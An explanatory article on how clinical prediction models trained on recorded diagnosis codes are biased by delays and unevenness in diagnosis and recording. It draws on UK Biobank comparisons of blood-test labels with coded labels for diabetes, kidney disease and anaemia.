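# Training medical models on labels that record when conditions were diagnosed, not when they began

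## How a diagnosis becomes a training label and what delay does to it

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the chance that a patient has, or will develop, a particular condition. Simple ones add up points for things like age, smoking and blood pressure. More recent ones use most of a patient's electronic health record, including past diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and visits. Hospitals and general practices use the estimates to decide whom to test, invite for screening or watch more closely.

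To build such a model, developers collect the records of past patients and attach a label to each, which is the answer the model should have given. Training then adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. For most conditions, the label comes from a diagnosis code, an entry from a standard list of diseases that clinicians and hospital coders attach to a visit, often for billing. Sometimes developers use a prescription instead. An insulin prescription, for example, can serve as a label for diabetes because few people without diabetes take insulin.

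A diagnosis code carries the date a health system recorded the condition. The condition may have begun years earlier, and some people who have it never get a code. Models trained on these codes therefore learn from a history of medical attention, which closely matches the history of disease for a broken hip but not for type 2 diabetes, which can go unnoticed for years.

### From record to label

To train a model to predict diabetes, a developer chooses a prediction time for each past patient, which is the date from which the model must predict. The patient's records from a set period before that date are the input, and the records from a set period after it determine the label. The 2020 review *Harnessing repeated measurements of predictor variables for clinical risk prediction* calls these periods the observation window and the prediction window. QRISK, a British score for cardiovascular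 disease, has a prediction window of ten years.

In *Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times on performance*, Hardin and Reps (2021) used American records of people taking drugs for high blood pressure. They tried observation windows ranging from 14 days to the patient's whole history, and predicted outcomes, including stroke and diabetes, from day 1 to day 365. A stroke usually takes the patient to hospital at once, so its code is recorded close to the event, but diabetes can go undiagnosed for some time. If the diabetes code is recorded on day 400, the patient enters the training data as a non-case, exactly like somebody who never gets diabetes, even if the disease was already there on day 1.

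Treating "no code" as "no disease" keeps untested patients in the training data. A model that learns only from tested patients may apply only to that small fraction of patients (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*), so developers tend to keep everyone and label the untested as negative. Many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory results, which makes an untested patient negative by definition.

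The inputs have the same ambiguity. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) gives the example of a model that allocates emergency beds based partly on past diagnoses. A patient without a code for heart failure may never have had it, or may have been treated for it at another institution that keeps its own records. The model cannot distinguish the two cases and assigns both patients the lower risk.

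### Four dates

Every label of this kind involves four dates: when the condition begins (onset), when a test could first detect it, when a clinician recognises it, and when somebody enters it in the record. The recognition delay is the full time from onset to the first recorded diagnosis. Different people and institutions are responsible for different parts of that delay.

The first gap, between the onset of a condition and the point when a test can detect it, depends on biology and the available tests. For diabetes, the usual test is HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and the conventional threshold is 48 mmol/mol. A person's HbA1c may rise for a long time before it reaches that threshold, through no one's fault. For conditions that develop this gradually, the date of onset is partly a matter of definition.

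Most of the interesting causes of delay fall between the second date and the third. The patient first has to reach a clinician. Oregon once held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, which created a rare experiment in access to care. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Expanding Medicaid lowers rates of depression, reduces financial strain*, coverage raised the probability of a diabetes diagnosis after the lottery by 3.8 percentage points, compared with a rate of 1.1% in the control group. Insurance does not cause diabetes, so most of the extra diagnoses must be of disease that was already present. The same experiment found no significant effect on diagnoses of hypertension or high cholesterol, so access is not always the bottleneck. Fear can also keep people away. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine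 Learning in Health Care*, cite a fall in autism diagnoses among Hispanic children in California after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship.

Somebody then has to order the test. In MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of admissions to a Boston hospital that many machine-learning researchers use, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely than white patients to get blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other common tests. This does not prove that doctors tested Black patients too little, because the two groups may have come in with different problems. Stroke allows a clearer comparison because later events usually reveal a stroke that the first doctor missed. Using these later events, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* that emergency physicians in Florida missed strokes in Black patients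 roughly twice as often as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less.

Doctors' beliefs about a disease also influence who gets tested for it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) found that physicians test for heart attacks both too much and too little, a pattern that financial incentives alone cannot easily explain. Their evidence on the psychology is only suggestive, but doctors seem to give too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom. Chen and colleagues note that women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and receive delayed care as a result.

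The last gap, between recognition and record, is more administrative than medical. For this reason, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) distinguish the date of recognition from the date of record in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, which compares British records with blood tests given to research volunteers regardless of clinical need. They caution that a clinician may reasonably judge that a borderline value needs no diagnosis, so a missing code does not by itself show that anyone missed anything.

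Schulz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data*, measured how far diagnosis codes lag behind other evidence in the same record. They searched the records of Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system in Connecticut, for patients with two outpatient blood pressure readings of 140/90 or more at least 30 days apart. Among those with no earlier code for hypertension, 36.4% got one between the two readings, about a quarter got one after the second reading, and 39.8% had none by their last visit, which came about two years after the second reading on average. Those coded after the second reading waited a mean of 389 days from that reading. This figure probably understates the delay, since it leaves out everyone who still had no code when the data ended. For diabetes, only 5.2% had no code by their last visit, and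 those who got one late waited a mean of 166 days. Schulz and colleagues did not investigate why codes were missing. A doctor may well have seen the readings, and even treated the patient, without adding the diagnosis to the list.

Hospitals differ greatly in how diligently they assign diagnosis codes. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared two children's hospitals, one in Toronto and one in California, on seven conditions that a laboratory result can define. The laboratory results were fairly similar, but the rates of coding were not. At a common threshold for mildly raised potassium, 5.7% of Toronto admissions and 7.5% of Californian ones had an abnormal result, but only 0.1% and 1.4% had the code. Across the seven conditions, the odds of a code were between 2.2 and 18.4 times higher in California. A model trained on the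 Toronto codes would learn that mildly raised potassium almost never occurs in children's hospitals.

Money accounts for some of this variation. Dragan, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices*, followed 359,311 Medicaid patients in New York State who had each stayed in at least two hospitals. When a patient went from a hospital with few privately insured patients to one with many, the bill listed 1.37 more diagnoses than the bills of patients who stayed only at hospitals with few. For patients going the other way, the bill listed 1.67 fewer. The pattern also held for strokes, heart attacks and arrivals by ambulance, when patients have little say in where they go, which makes it less likely that the difference comes from sicker people choosing richer hospitals. The likely explanation is that private insurers pay more, so hospitals with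 many privately insured patients invest in thorough coding and then apply it to everyone.

Health systems without American-style billing show similar effects. The 2023 study *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records* found that English general practices differ substantially in how often they enter codes, even after adjusting for patients' age, ethnicity, deprivation and chronic illness. Hypertension diagnoses in Finland's primary-care register more than doubled between 2018 and 2024. *Discrepancies in the register of primary health care visits* (2025) lists the register's widening coverage and a reform that ties regional funding to recorded need as possible reasons.

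### What the model estimates

Training pushes a model towards the probability of its label. If the label is a recorded diagnosis, and if nobody gets a code without having the disease, that probability splits into two factors:

P(recorded | inputs) = P(disease | inputs) × P(recorded | disease, inputs)

The probability that a patient has a recorded diagnosis is the product of two factors. The first, the probability that the patient has the condition, is the one doctors want. The second is the recording propensity, the probability that a person who has the condition also has a record of it. Suppose two patients each have a 20% chance of having a disease, and the health system would record it within the prediction window in 80% of people like the first and 40% of people like the second. A perfectly trained model gives them 16% and 8%. Both figures are correct probabilities of a recorded diagnosis,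 but they rank the first patient at twice the risk of the second when the two are equally likely to be ill.

If a condition were equally likely to be recorded in every patient who had it, little harm would follow, because all the estimates would be too low by the same proportion and the patients would still be ranked correctly. The harm is greater when that likelihood varies with the model's inputs, such as age, address, number of past visits or hospital.

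A larger dataset does not help with this. It reduces the random error in the model's estimate of P(recorded | inputs) but does not change that quantity. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from the American health-records company Epic Systems that learn to predict the next event in a patient's record. The models were trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. Their predictions improved steadily as the models and the data grew, and they often matched or beat models built for a single task. But the training events were recorded events, and diagnosis predictions were judged by whether the code later appeared.

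Delphi-2M, a smaller model of the same type, also learned patterns in how its training data were collected. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on first recorded diagnoses from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, to predict rates for more than a thousand diseases. Some participants had no linked hospital records for some periods, and these gaps affected the model's predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher in people whose history already contained another hospital record. Some of that difference is surely real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues judged that part of it was an artefact of how UK Biobank had assembled its data.

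Separating the two factors requires outside information or an assumption about how diagnoses are recorded. The statistical methods that attempt this differ mainly in which assumption they make.

### Two groups with identical labels

A small calculation shows how much illness a set of labels can miss. In two hypothetical groups, 1 person per 100 develops a disease each year. The mean wait for a diagnosis is 1 year in the first group and 6 years in the second. Everyone who develops the disease is eventually diagnosed, nobody dies, and these conditions have held for a long time. The waits follow an exponential distribution, so a person's chance of being diagnosed in the next month does not depend on how long they have already waited.

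Because the situation is stable, as many people leave the pool of undiagnosed illness each year as enter it. Both groups therefore have 1 new diagnosis per 100 people a year, and they look equally healthy if judged only by the labels. They differ in how many people are ill but undiagnosed. That number equals the number who become ill each year multiplied by the mean wait for a diagnosis in years. It comes to 1 person per 100 in the first group and 6 per 100 in the second.

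If a label counts patients as cases only when a diagnosis appears within one year, everyone in the pool who is still undiagnosed after a year enters the training data as healthy. With the mean wait measured in years, this is a fraction e^(−1/mean wait) of the pool, or 37% in the first group and 85% in the second.

| | Mean wait 1 year | Mean wait 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100 people a year | 1 | 1 |
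| New diagnoses per 100 people a year | 1 | 1 |
| Ill and undiagnosed, per 100 people | 1 | 6 |
| Share of these whom a one-year label counts as healthy | 37% | 85% |
| Share of labelled cases who were already ill at the prediction time | 63% | 92% |

The last row follows from the others. In the slow group, nearly everyone who gets a diagnosis this year was already ill when the year began. A model that appears to forecast new disease in that group is mostly predicting when doctors will diagnose disease that patients already have.

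The example so far assumes that everyone who is ill is eventually diagnosed. If 30% of the second group's cases never are, its recorded rate falls to 0.7 per 100 a year, below the first group's rate of 1, and it looks like the safer group. But once the number of people awaiting diagnosis is steady, 4.2 per 100 in the second group are ill and will be diagnosed later, while those who will never be diagnosed accumulate at 0.3 per 100 a year. After ten years, about 7 per 100 in the second group have undiagnosed illness, compared with 1 per 100 in the first. A clinic that used the recorded rates to decide which group to test would choose the wrong one.

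Delayed diagnosis and permanent non-diagnosis both leave sick people without a code, but they damage the data differently. Delay puts the right number of cases in the wrong years, so a longer prediction window recovers many of them. In the slow group, the share of undiagnosed people who count as healthy drops from 85% to 43% with a five-year label and to 19% with a ten-year label. People who never get the code still count as healthy, however long the window is.

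With the longer window, more patients move away or die before it closes, so their correct label is never known (statisticians call this censoring). The longer window also mixes people who are already ill with people who fall ill later. In the fast group, four out of five people with a positive five-year label were not yet ill at the prediction time. Such a label suits a programme that aims to prevent future disease, but it is poorly suited to case finding, which is the choice of which people without a diagnosis to test now.

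The two recorded rates also stay equal only while the situation is stable. If the second group's mean wait suddenly dropped from 6 years to 1, about 4.2 people per 100 would be diagnosed in the following year, even though people would still be developing the disease at the old rate. A model trained on that year's data would estimate the group's risk of new disease at about four times its real value. Shorter waits may partly explain the jump in diabetes diagnoses after the Oregon lottery.

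### Measuring accuracy against late labels

The most common measure of a prediction model's performance is the AUROC (also called the c-statistic), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every patient's predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged.

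Two further measures apply once a clinic has chosen a threshold above which it will act. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it can be low for a rare condition even when sensitivity is high.

One can grade diagnosis codes in the same way, with a laboratory result as the reference. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues the codes had a mean sensitivity of 0.203: four out of five admissions with the abnormal result had no code. Of the admissions without the abnormal result, 1.6% had the code anyway. Among 1,000 admissions of which 100 have the abnormality, that works out at about 20 correct codes and 14 incorrect ones, a positive predictive value of roughly 59%. (These are averages over several thresholds. A code for a mild case counts as an error against the threshold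 for a severe one, so the codes are somewhat better than this makes them look.)

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing who really has the condition, and most evaluations take that from the record as well. In the two groups above, where everyone with the disease is eventually diagnosed, a perfect detector would be a sign present in every person with undiagnosed disease and in nobody else. Its true positive predictive value would be 100%. Measured against one-year labels, the value would be 63% in the fast group and 15% in the slow group, where most of the people it correctly flags are not diagnosed within the year. A committee reading those figures could easily conclude that the detector does not work in the slow group and switch it off where it would do the most good. The AUROC errs in the opposite direction, making the detector look better in the slow group (0.93) than in the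 fast group (0.81), because nearly all the labelled cases in the slow group are people who carry the sign.

### When learning carries over between groups

Now suppose that nobody knows about the sign, and a model has to learn it from the one-year labels of both groups, combined in equal numbers. If the inputs contain no hint of which group a patient belongs to, the model can only learn the average across the two. Of all the people with the sign, 22% are diagnosed within the year, against about 0.2% of those without it. A score of 22% is far too low as a probability of disease, but it still ranks every ill person above every healthy one. Because the quickly diagnosed patients raise the score for everyone with the sign, a clinic that tests everybody who scores above 20% will find every ill person in both groups, including those in the slow group who were labelled healthy.

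If the model's inputs do include the group, it predicts 63% for patients with the sign in the first group and 15% for those in the second. Both predictions are accurate for the label, but the same 20% threshold now flags every patient with the sign in the first group and none in the second. Removing the group from the inputs may not prevent this, because other inputs, such as postcode or the number of past visits, can stand in for it.

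Chang and colleagues worked out more general conditions for when doctors test one group less readily than another and untested patients are labeled negative. With a one-year label, a late diagnosis has the same effect as a missing test. If the two groups have the same mix of patient characteristics, and those characteristics carry the same risk in both, unequal testing produces no difference in ranking accuracy between them. If the mix differs, the effect depends largely on which group is tested less. In simulations with ten invented patient characteristics, undertesting the lower-risk group left the two groups' AUROCs within 0.01 of each other, even when doctors missed almost all of that group's cases. Undertesting the higher-risk group, which had most of the cases, produced a gap that widened as testing got worse.

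The advice about inputs reverses when the disease presents differently in the two groups. Chang and colleagues proved that the gap can still vanish in this case, but the model has to know the patient's group, and within each group doctors must always be more likely to test patients at higher true risk. Whether giving a model the group variable helps or harms therefore depends on whether the disease presents the same way in both groups, which is hard to establish from labels that are missing at different rates. The proofs also make favorable assumptions, namely that tests are accurate and that the inputs completely determine the disease. They cover only the difference between groups in ranking, so a model can close that gap and still underestimate everyone's risk.

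That work relies on the assumption that every patient has at least some small chance of a test, whatever their apparent risk. This matters particularly for people who never get a diagnosis, because without that chance the model may have nothing to learn from. If the 30% who went without a diagnosis in the second group were a random selection of its cases, others like them would still supply positive labels. If they all had an unusual form of the disease, such as a heart attack without chest pain, the model could learn to recognise that form only from cases diagnosed in the first group. If doctors in neither group test for a form, the training data contain no positive examples of it, and a bigger dataset only adds more of these patients with the label "healthy".

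## Diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia: blood tests compared with recorded diagnoses

Counting the sick people whom a label marks as healthy requires testing people whom no doctor had a reason to test. UK Biobank enrolled about 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010, nearly all aged 40 to 70, and analysed their blood whether or not they felt ill. Neither the participants nor their doctors learned the HbA1c results, so a high value could not itself lead to a diagnosis of diabetes. The participants' medical records show whether and when a doctor diagnosed it anyway.

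Jeong and colleagues used these data to measure how long diagnoses take to appear and how much the delay harms a model's performance. Their study is the most direct test so far because they trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the same people's blood results, then compared how much undiagnosed disease each model found.

### How long the records lagged

The study covers 186,449 participants whose general practice records reached back at least a year before enrolment, and examines three conditions that a blood test can largely define. The threshold for diabetes was the conventional HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol. For anaemia, it was a haemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. The test for chronic kidney disease was the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which gauges how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories can calculate eGFR from creatinine or cystatin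 C, and participants counted as having the disease only if both estimates were below 60.

The researchers compared these "disease-range values" with everything in each participant's records up to enrolment. They accepted a diagnosis code, a diagnosis the participant reported at enrolment, or a prescription for iron or a glucose-lowering drug as a record of the condition. Even with this broad definition, many people with disease-range values had no record.

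| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a disease-range value | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Of these, no record at enrolment | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Of those without a record, share who got one within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Share who got a record within a year of a first abnormal result in general practice | 81% | 37% | 38% |

The last row concerns people whose own doctors later found the same abnormality, which happened often. In the English and Welsh records, general practices repeated the relevant test in at least 85% of each group over a median follow-up of 7.3 years. An abnormal result usually led to a recorded diagnosis within a year for diabetes, but usually not for kidney disease or anaemia. For those two conditions, a second abnormal result at least 90 days later was no more likely to lead to one. Within a year of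 that second result, 36% of the remaining kidney group and 24% of the remaining anaemia group had a recorded diagnosis. Much of the delay in recording these two conditions therefore comes after the test, when a doctor either decides that the result needs no diagnosis or does not enter one.

A second estimate for diabetes comes from the same biobank. Young, McGovern and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay*, counted an abnormal blood result in general practice as a diagnosis, even if no code followed. Their figures therefore measure the time until a doctor found the disease and exclude any further delay in recording it. Of 166,846 participants without a diagnosis, 1,703 had an HbA1c in the diabetes range. The median time to diagnosis in this group was 2.2 years, and 87.7% had a diagnosis by the end of follow-up. The median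 HbA1c was 51.3 at enrolment and 58.2 at diagnosis, so for many of these people the disease had got worse before it was diagnosed.

The wait for a diagnosis also varied by year of enrolment, falling from 2.3 years for people who enrolled in 2008 to 1.8 years for those who enrolled in 2010. Young and colleagues suggest that doctors were testing more, partly because in 2011 the World Health Organization approved diagnosing diabetes with HbA1c, a test that is easier to perform than the older fasting test. A developer who pools records from several years therefore combines labels with different delays.

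Disease that looked new in the records had often been present earlier. Jeong and colleagues found that, among participants first recorded as having diabetes in the year after enrolment, 48% already had blood test results in the diabetes range when they enrolled, and another 26% had results just below it. Among those first recorded two to five years after enrolment, only 13% had results in the diabetes range when they enrolled.

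Recording was also uneven, which puts patients in the wrong order of risk. The researchers used inputs such as age, address-related information and recent visits, but no diagnosis codes, to predict which people with disease-range values already had a recorded diagnosis. When they sorted the diabetes group into tenths by predicted likelihood of having a record, 20% of people in the lowest tenth had one, compared with 98% in the highest. The AUROC of the prediction was 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney disease and 0.67 for anaemia. Some of this is circular, since people who know they have diabetes see their doctor more and get regular HbA1c tests. But a model trained on recorded diagnoses will learn the same circular signal, which doesn't help find people who have yet to be diagnosed.

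### Four labels, one set of inputs

Jeong and colleagues next trained models that differed in their labels but had identical inputs. They tried four labels:

- The *recorded* label is positive for people who had a record at enrolment.
- The *measured* label is positive for people with a disease-range blood value.
- The *combined* label is positive for people with either.
- The *incident* label is positive for people who got their first record within a set time after enrolment (one, two or five years).

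The recorded and combined models were trained on all training participants, but the measured and incident models were trained only on those with no recorded diagnosis at enrolment, since a case-finding programme would choose from this group.

The inputs were 627 columns of data from before enrolment. Sixty-seven held demographic and administrative information, 48 described recent use of health care, and 512 counted diagnosis and other codes from the previous year. The inputs excluded the blood results from enrolment. The researchers also removed codes for the relevant laboratory tests, because an order for an HbA1c test can reveal that a doctor suspects diabetes.

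They fitted two kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up the inputs with a weight for each. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. Every model then scored people it had not seen in training and who had no record of the condition. The researchers took the top-scoring 10%, as a clinic with a limited number of tests might, and counted how many had a disease-range value. For gradient boosting, the numbers found per 1,000 tested were:

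| Training label | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random testing) | 7.5 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Recorded | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Combined | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Incident, five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Measured | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

The models trained on recorded diagnoses did much better than random testing, but they found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than the models trained on blood results. A clinic using a model trained on recorded diagnoses would need 15 tests to find one person with anaemia, compared with 11 using a model trained on blood results. For diabetes, it would need 66 tests compared with 49.

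This loss cannot all be attributed to late diagnosis, because the two models also differ in their training populations. The recorded-label model learned mostly from people who had known about their condition for some time, and whose records contained many check-ups and treatments. The measured-label model's training data did not include these people. The combined label helps to separate the two effects because it uses the same training population as the recorded label and adds only the missing cases. The model trained on the recorded label found 8% to 20% fewer cases than the one trained on the combined label.

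The incident label depends entirely on when doctors made a diagnosis, yet for diabetes, the model trained on it did as well as the one trained on the blood test. Late labels therefore did no measurable harm to the diabetes model, but learning from patients who already had the diagnosis did. For kidney disease, the model trained on the incident label found 9% fewer cases than the one trained on the measured label, and for anaemia it found 26% fewer. These results are roughly what one would expect from the recognition rates. Four in five people with unrecorded diabetes had a recorded diagnosis within five years, enough for a model to learn what undiagnosed diabetes looks like, but fewer than one in three people with unrecorded anaemia did.

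Adding inputs could make a model trained on recorded diagnoses worse. The logistic model trained on recorded diabetes found 17.6 cases per 1,000 tests when it used only the 67 demographic and administrative columns, but 14.3 when it used all 627. The model trained on blood results found about 18.5 either way. The extra columns describe a patient's dealings with doctors, and in people with known diabetes many of those dealings result from the diagnosis.

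In one comparison the recorded label lost nothing. For kidney disease, the logistic models trained on recorded and measured labels found practically the same number of cases (12.7 and 12.6 per 1,000). The measured-label model fitted badly, probably because it had only about 500 positive examples from which to learn 627 weights. Without the 512 code columns its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81, and the recorded label again came out behind, by 17%. Recorded cases of kidney disease were about ten times as numerous as unrecorded ones. A developer with a small number of blood tests and a large number of diagnosis codes may thus face a real choice between a scarce label and a biased one. (A statistical correction for uneven recording, which belongs with the other corrections discussed later, recovered part of the loss.)

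The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of label. In Young and colleagues' study, people with a body mass index of 30 or more made up about 23% of those without a diabetes diagnosis and 58.5% of those with undiagnosed diabetes. Finding half the cases required testing 26% of people with Jeong and colleagues' measured-label model, whose inputs did not include body mass index, and 32% with the recorded-label model. The comparison is rough because the two studies define undiagnosed diabetes a little differently, but body mass index seems to be at least as useful here as a year of diagnosis codes.

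### When later diagnoses are the test

Most evaluations also take their outcomes from the record, and this can change which model looks best. Jeong and colleagues scored their boosting models for anaemia in both ways, on the same people:

| Training label | AUROC for anaemia at enrolment | AUROC for a record of anaemia within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Combined | 0.678 | 0.648 |
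| Recorded | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Incident, five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

Of the four models, the incident-label model was the best at predicting later diagnoses but the worst at detecting anaemia that people already had. A hospital that compared the models using its own records would therefore choose it. In a case-finding programme that tested the 10% of people ranked highest by the model, the hospital would find 68 people with anaemia per 1,000 tests. It would find 92 with the model that was best at detecting existing anaemia, which ranked last at predicting diagnoses.

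Slow recognition is only part of the reason. Only about 15% of participants whose first record of anaemia came within five years of enrolment were already anaemic when they enrolled. Most of the others presumably became anaemic later, and identifying them in advance is useful, but it is not case finding. The incident-label model predicts future anaemia fairly well but detects existing anaemia poorly, and an evaluation against later diagnoses cannot separate these two abilities.

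For kidney disease, the ranking of the measured and incident labels also reversed, but by smaller margins. For diabetes, the two models were about equal at detecting existing disease (0.680 and 0.677), and the incident-label model was better at predicting diagnoses. The incident-label model probably did as well at detecting existing diabetes because HbA1c tends to rise gradually. About a quarter of the people who got a diabetes record within five years were already in the diabetes range at enrolment, and another third were just below it, so people who would soon have diabetes looked much like those who already did.

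### Who gets a record, and who gets a test

Among participants with unrecorded anaemia, those who were poorer or non-white tended to get a recorded diagnosis sooner. Studies of undertesting in American emergency departments might have suggested the opposite. Within five years, 36% of the most deprived fifth had a record, compared with 25% of the least deprived fifth, as did 44% of non-white participants, compared with 30% of white participants. Poorer and non-white participants had also been more likely to have a record at enrolment.

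Worse anaemia does not explain the differences, which hardly changed when Jeong and colleagues adjusted for how far each person's haemoglobin was below the threshold. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease and thalassaemia, which are more common in non-white participants and count as anaemia in the coding system, explain a little. Without those codes, the gap between non-white and white participants fell from 14 percentage points to 11. The data do not show why the rest of the gap exists, or whether doctors caught the anaemia at an earlier stage in non-white participants, since nobody knows when it began.

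For diabetes the differences were smaller and less certain. Non-white participants were somewhat slower to have their diabetes recorded (75% within five years, against 82%), but the difference could be chance. Young and colleagues found no clear link between the wait and either ethnicity or deprivation, though with only 192 non-white people in their undiagnosed group they could easily have missed one. They did find longer waits among women and among people without obesity. Established diabetes risk scores were also worse at identifying undiagnosed people without obesity, so doctors and risk scores seem to miss some of the same patients.

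The choice of label had its largest effect on the ethnicity of the people the diabetes models selected. The recorded-label model selected 26% of non-white participants for testing and identified 32% of those with unrecorded diabetes, while the measured-label model selected 74% and identified 89%. Both models identified 18% of white participants with unrecorded diabetes, so the measured label's entire advantage for diabetes came from testing more non-white people.

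The jump from 32% to 89% is not clearly an improvement. About 3% of the non-white participants whom the measured-label model selected had a disease-range value, compared with 2.6% of all non-white participants, so within this group the model did little better than testing everyone. But only 1.6% of the white participants it selected had such a value, so a test was still about twice as likely to find diabetes in the non-white participants it selected. A health service that wanted to find the most cases with a fixed number of tests would have no reason to object to these selections.

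The blood test may also be biased, however. Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that HbA1c runs higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. If so, some of the extra cases result from measurement error, and a model trained on the test results would learn that error, just as models trained on recorded diagnoses learn doctors' habits.

The measured label helped some groups but not others. For anaemia, it raised the share of men's cases that were found from 12% to 23%, and the share found in people under 55 from 25% to 43%. For kidney disease, it moved tests towards people aged 65 and over, and the share of cases found in people under 55 fell from 12% to 4%, though this group had only 48 cases.

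### Objections

All of these results use a single blood sample to decide who had each condition. This is a serious weakness for anaemia, because many of the "missed" cases may have been temporary. UK Biobank invited some participants back in 2012 and 2013, and 516 of those who returned had been in the anaemia range at enrolment without a record of anaemia. By the return visit, 64 of them had a record, and only 26% of the other 452 were still anaemic. Even if all 64 had stayed anaemic until they were treated, the anaemia would have lasted in only about 35% of the 516.

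The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 70% for diabetes and 73% for kidney disease, but these figures come from only 44 and 66 people. The longer follow-up by Young and colleagues is more reassuring for diabetes. Only 6.9% of their undiagnosed group later had a result below the threshold in general practice before any diagnosis, and more than half of these people were later diagnosed.

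To address this objection, Jeong and colleagues scored the same models again, counting only clearly abnormal values, which are less likely to come from normal variation. The gap between the labels should have shrunk if borderline cases had created it, but it grew. For haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, the recorded label yielded 48% fewer cases than the measured label, compared with 29% fewer at the ordinary threshold. For an HbA1c of 53 or more, it yielded 32% fewer, compared with 26%. Too few people had severe unrecorded kidney disease for the same check. These results are good evidence that the loss is real, but the figure of 62% for unrecorded anaemia still depends on a single sample and the ordinary threshold, and it falls to 50% at the stricter one.

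Clinical judgement about borderline values probably explains some of the missing records too. Among people whose haemoglobin was less than 0.5 g/dL below the anaemia threshold, 23% had a recorded diagnosis within five years, compared with 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below. Doctors were also quicker to record anaemia with small red blood cells, which are typical of iron deficiency, than anaemia with cells of normal size. Still, nearly half of the people with the lowest haemoglobin had no recorded diagnosis after five years, and severity made almost no difference to the rate at which kidney disease was recorded.

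The researchers add that the reason for a missing code makes no difference to a model, which learns from the code's absence either way. That is true of what the model learns, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the additional cases are worth finding. If a doctor was right to ignore a slightly low haemoglobin, a model that flags it only creates work. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how patients would benefit from being found.

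People who volunteer for a research cohort tend to be healthier and better off than most people, and perhaps more willing to see their doctor, so the delays found in the cohort are probably shorter than those in the general population. *Risk factors for pre-diabetes and undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in England* (Macey, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) analysed blood tests from a survey designed to represent adults in English households. About 7% showed evidence of type 2 diabetes, and 30% of these had no diagnosis, according to Diabetes on the Net's *Analysis reveals extent of undiagnosed type 2 diabetes*. The comparable figure in UK Biobank was 19%, although the survey covered later years and a wider range of ages. It is unclear how the gap between the labels would change in the general population. Within UK Biobank, the gap was fairly stable and appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of condition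 and supplier of general practice records.

### Delphi-2M and the traces of data collection

Each of these models predicts a single condition, whereas Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from the same biobank, predicts more than a thousand. Shmatko and colleagues built it by modifying GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that predicts the next fragment of a text from the preceding ones. Instead of text, Delphi-2M uses a medical history, in which each entry is a diagnosis code and the person's age when it first appeared in the records. The model also receives the person's sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. Because healthy people can go decades without an entry, the researchers inserted artificial "no event" entries at random, about one every five years, so that the model could update its predictions as people aged.

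Delphi-2M tracks age where a language model tracks word order, because a gap of ten years between two diagnoses means something different from a gap of a week. It outputs a daily rate for each disease and for death. If the rate for disease *i* is λᵢ and all the rates add up to Λ, the next event is disease *i* with probability λᵢ/Λ, and the average wait for the next event is 1/Λ days. The model can generate an entire possible future for a patient by repeatedly drawing an event and a waiting time at random from these rates and adding them to the history.

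Delphi-2M predicts diagnoses well, although with about 2.2 million parameters it is tiny compared with most language models. Its average AUROC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76 in people whose records it had not been trained on, and about 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. When Shmatko and colleagues applied it without retraining to the records of 1.9 million Danes, the average was 0.67. But for diabetes, a single HbA1c result predicted diagnoses better than Delphi-2M did from the whole medical history.

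The Danish result suggests that much of what the model learned holds outside UK Biobank. It cannot show whether the model finds undiagnosed disease, because the Danish outcomes were also recorded diagnoses, in this case from hospitals. A model can predict recorded diagnoses well and still perform poorly when checked against blood tests, as the anaemia models did.

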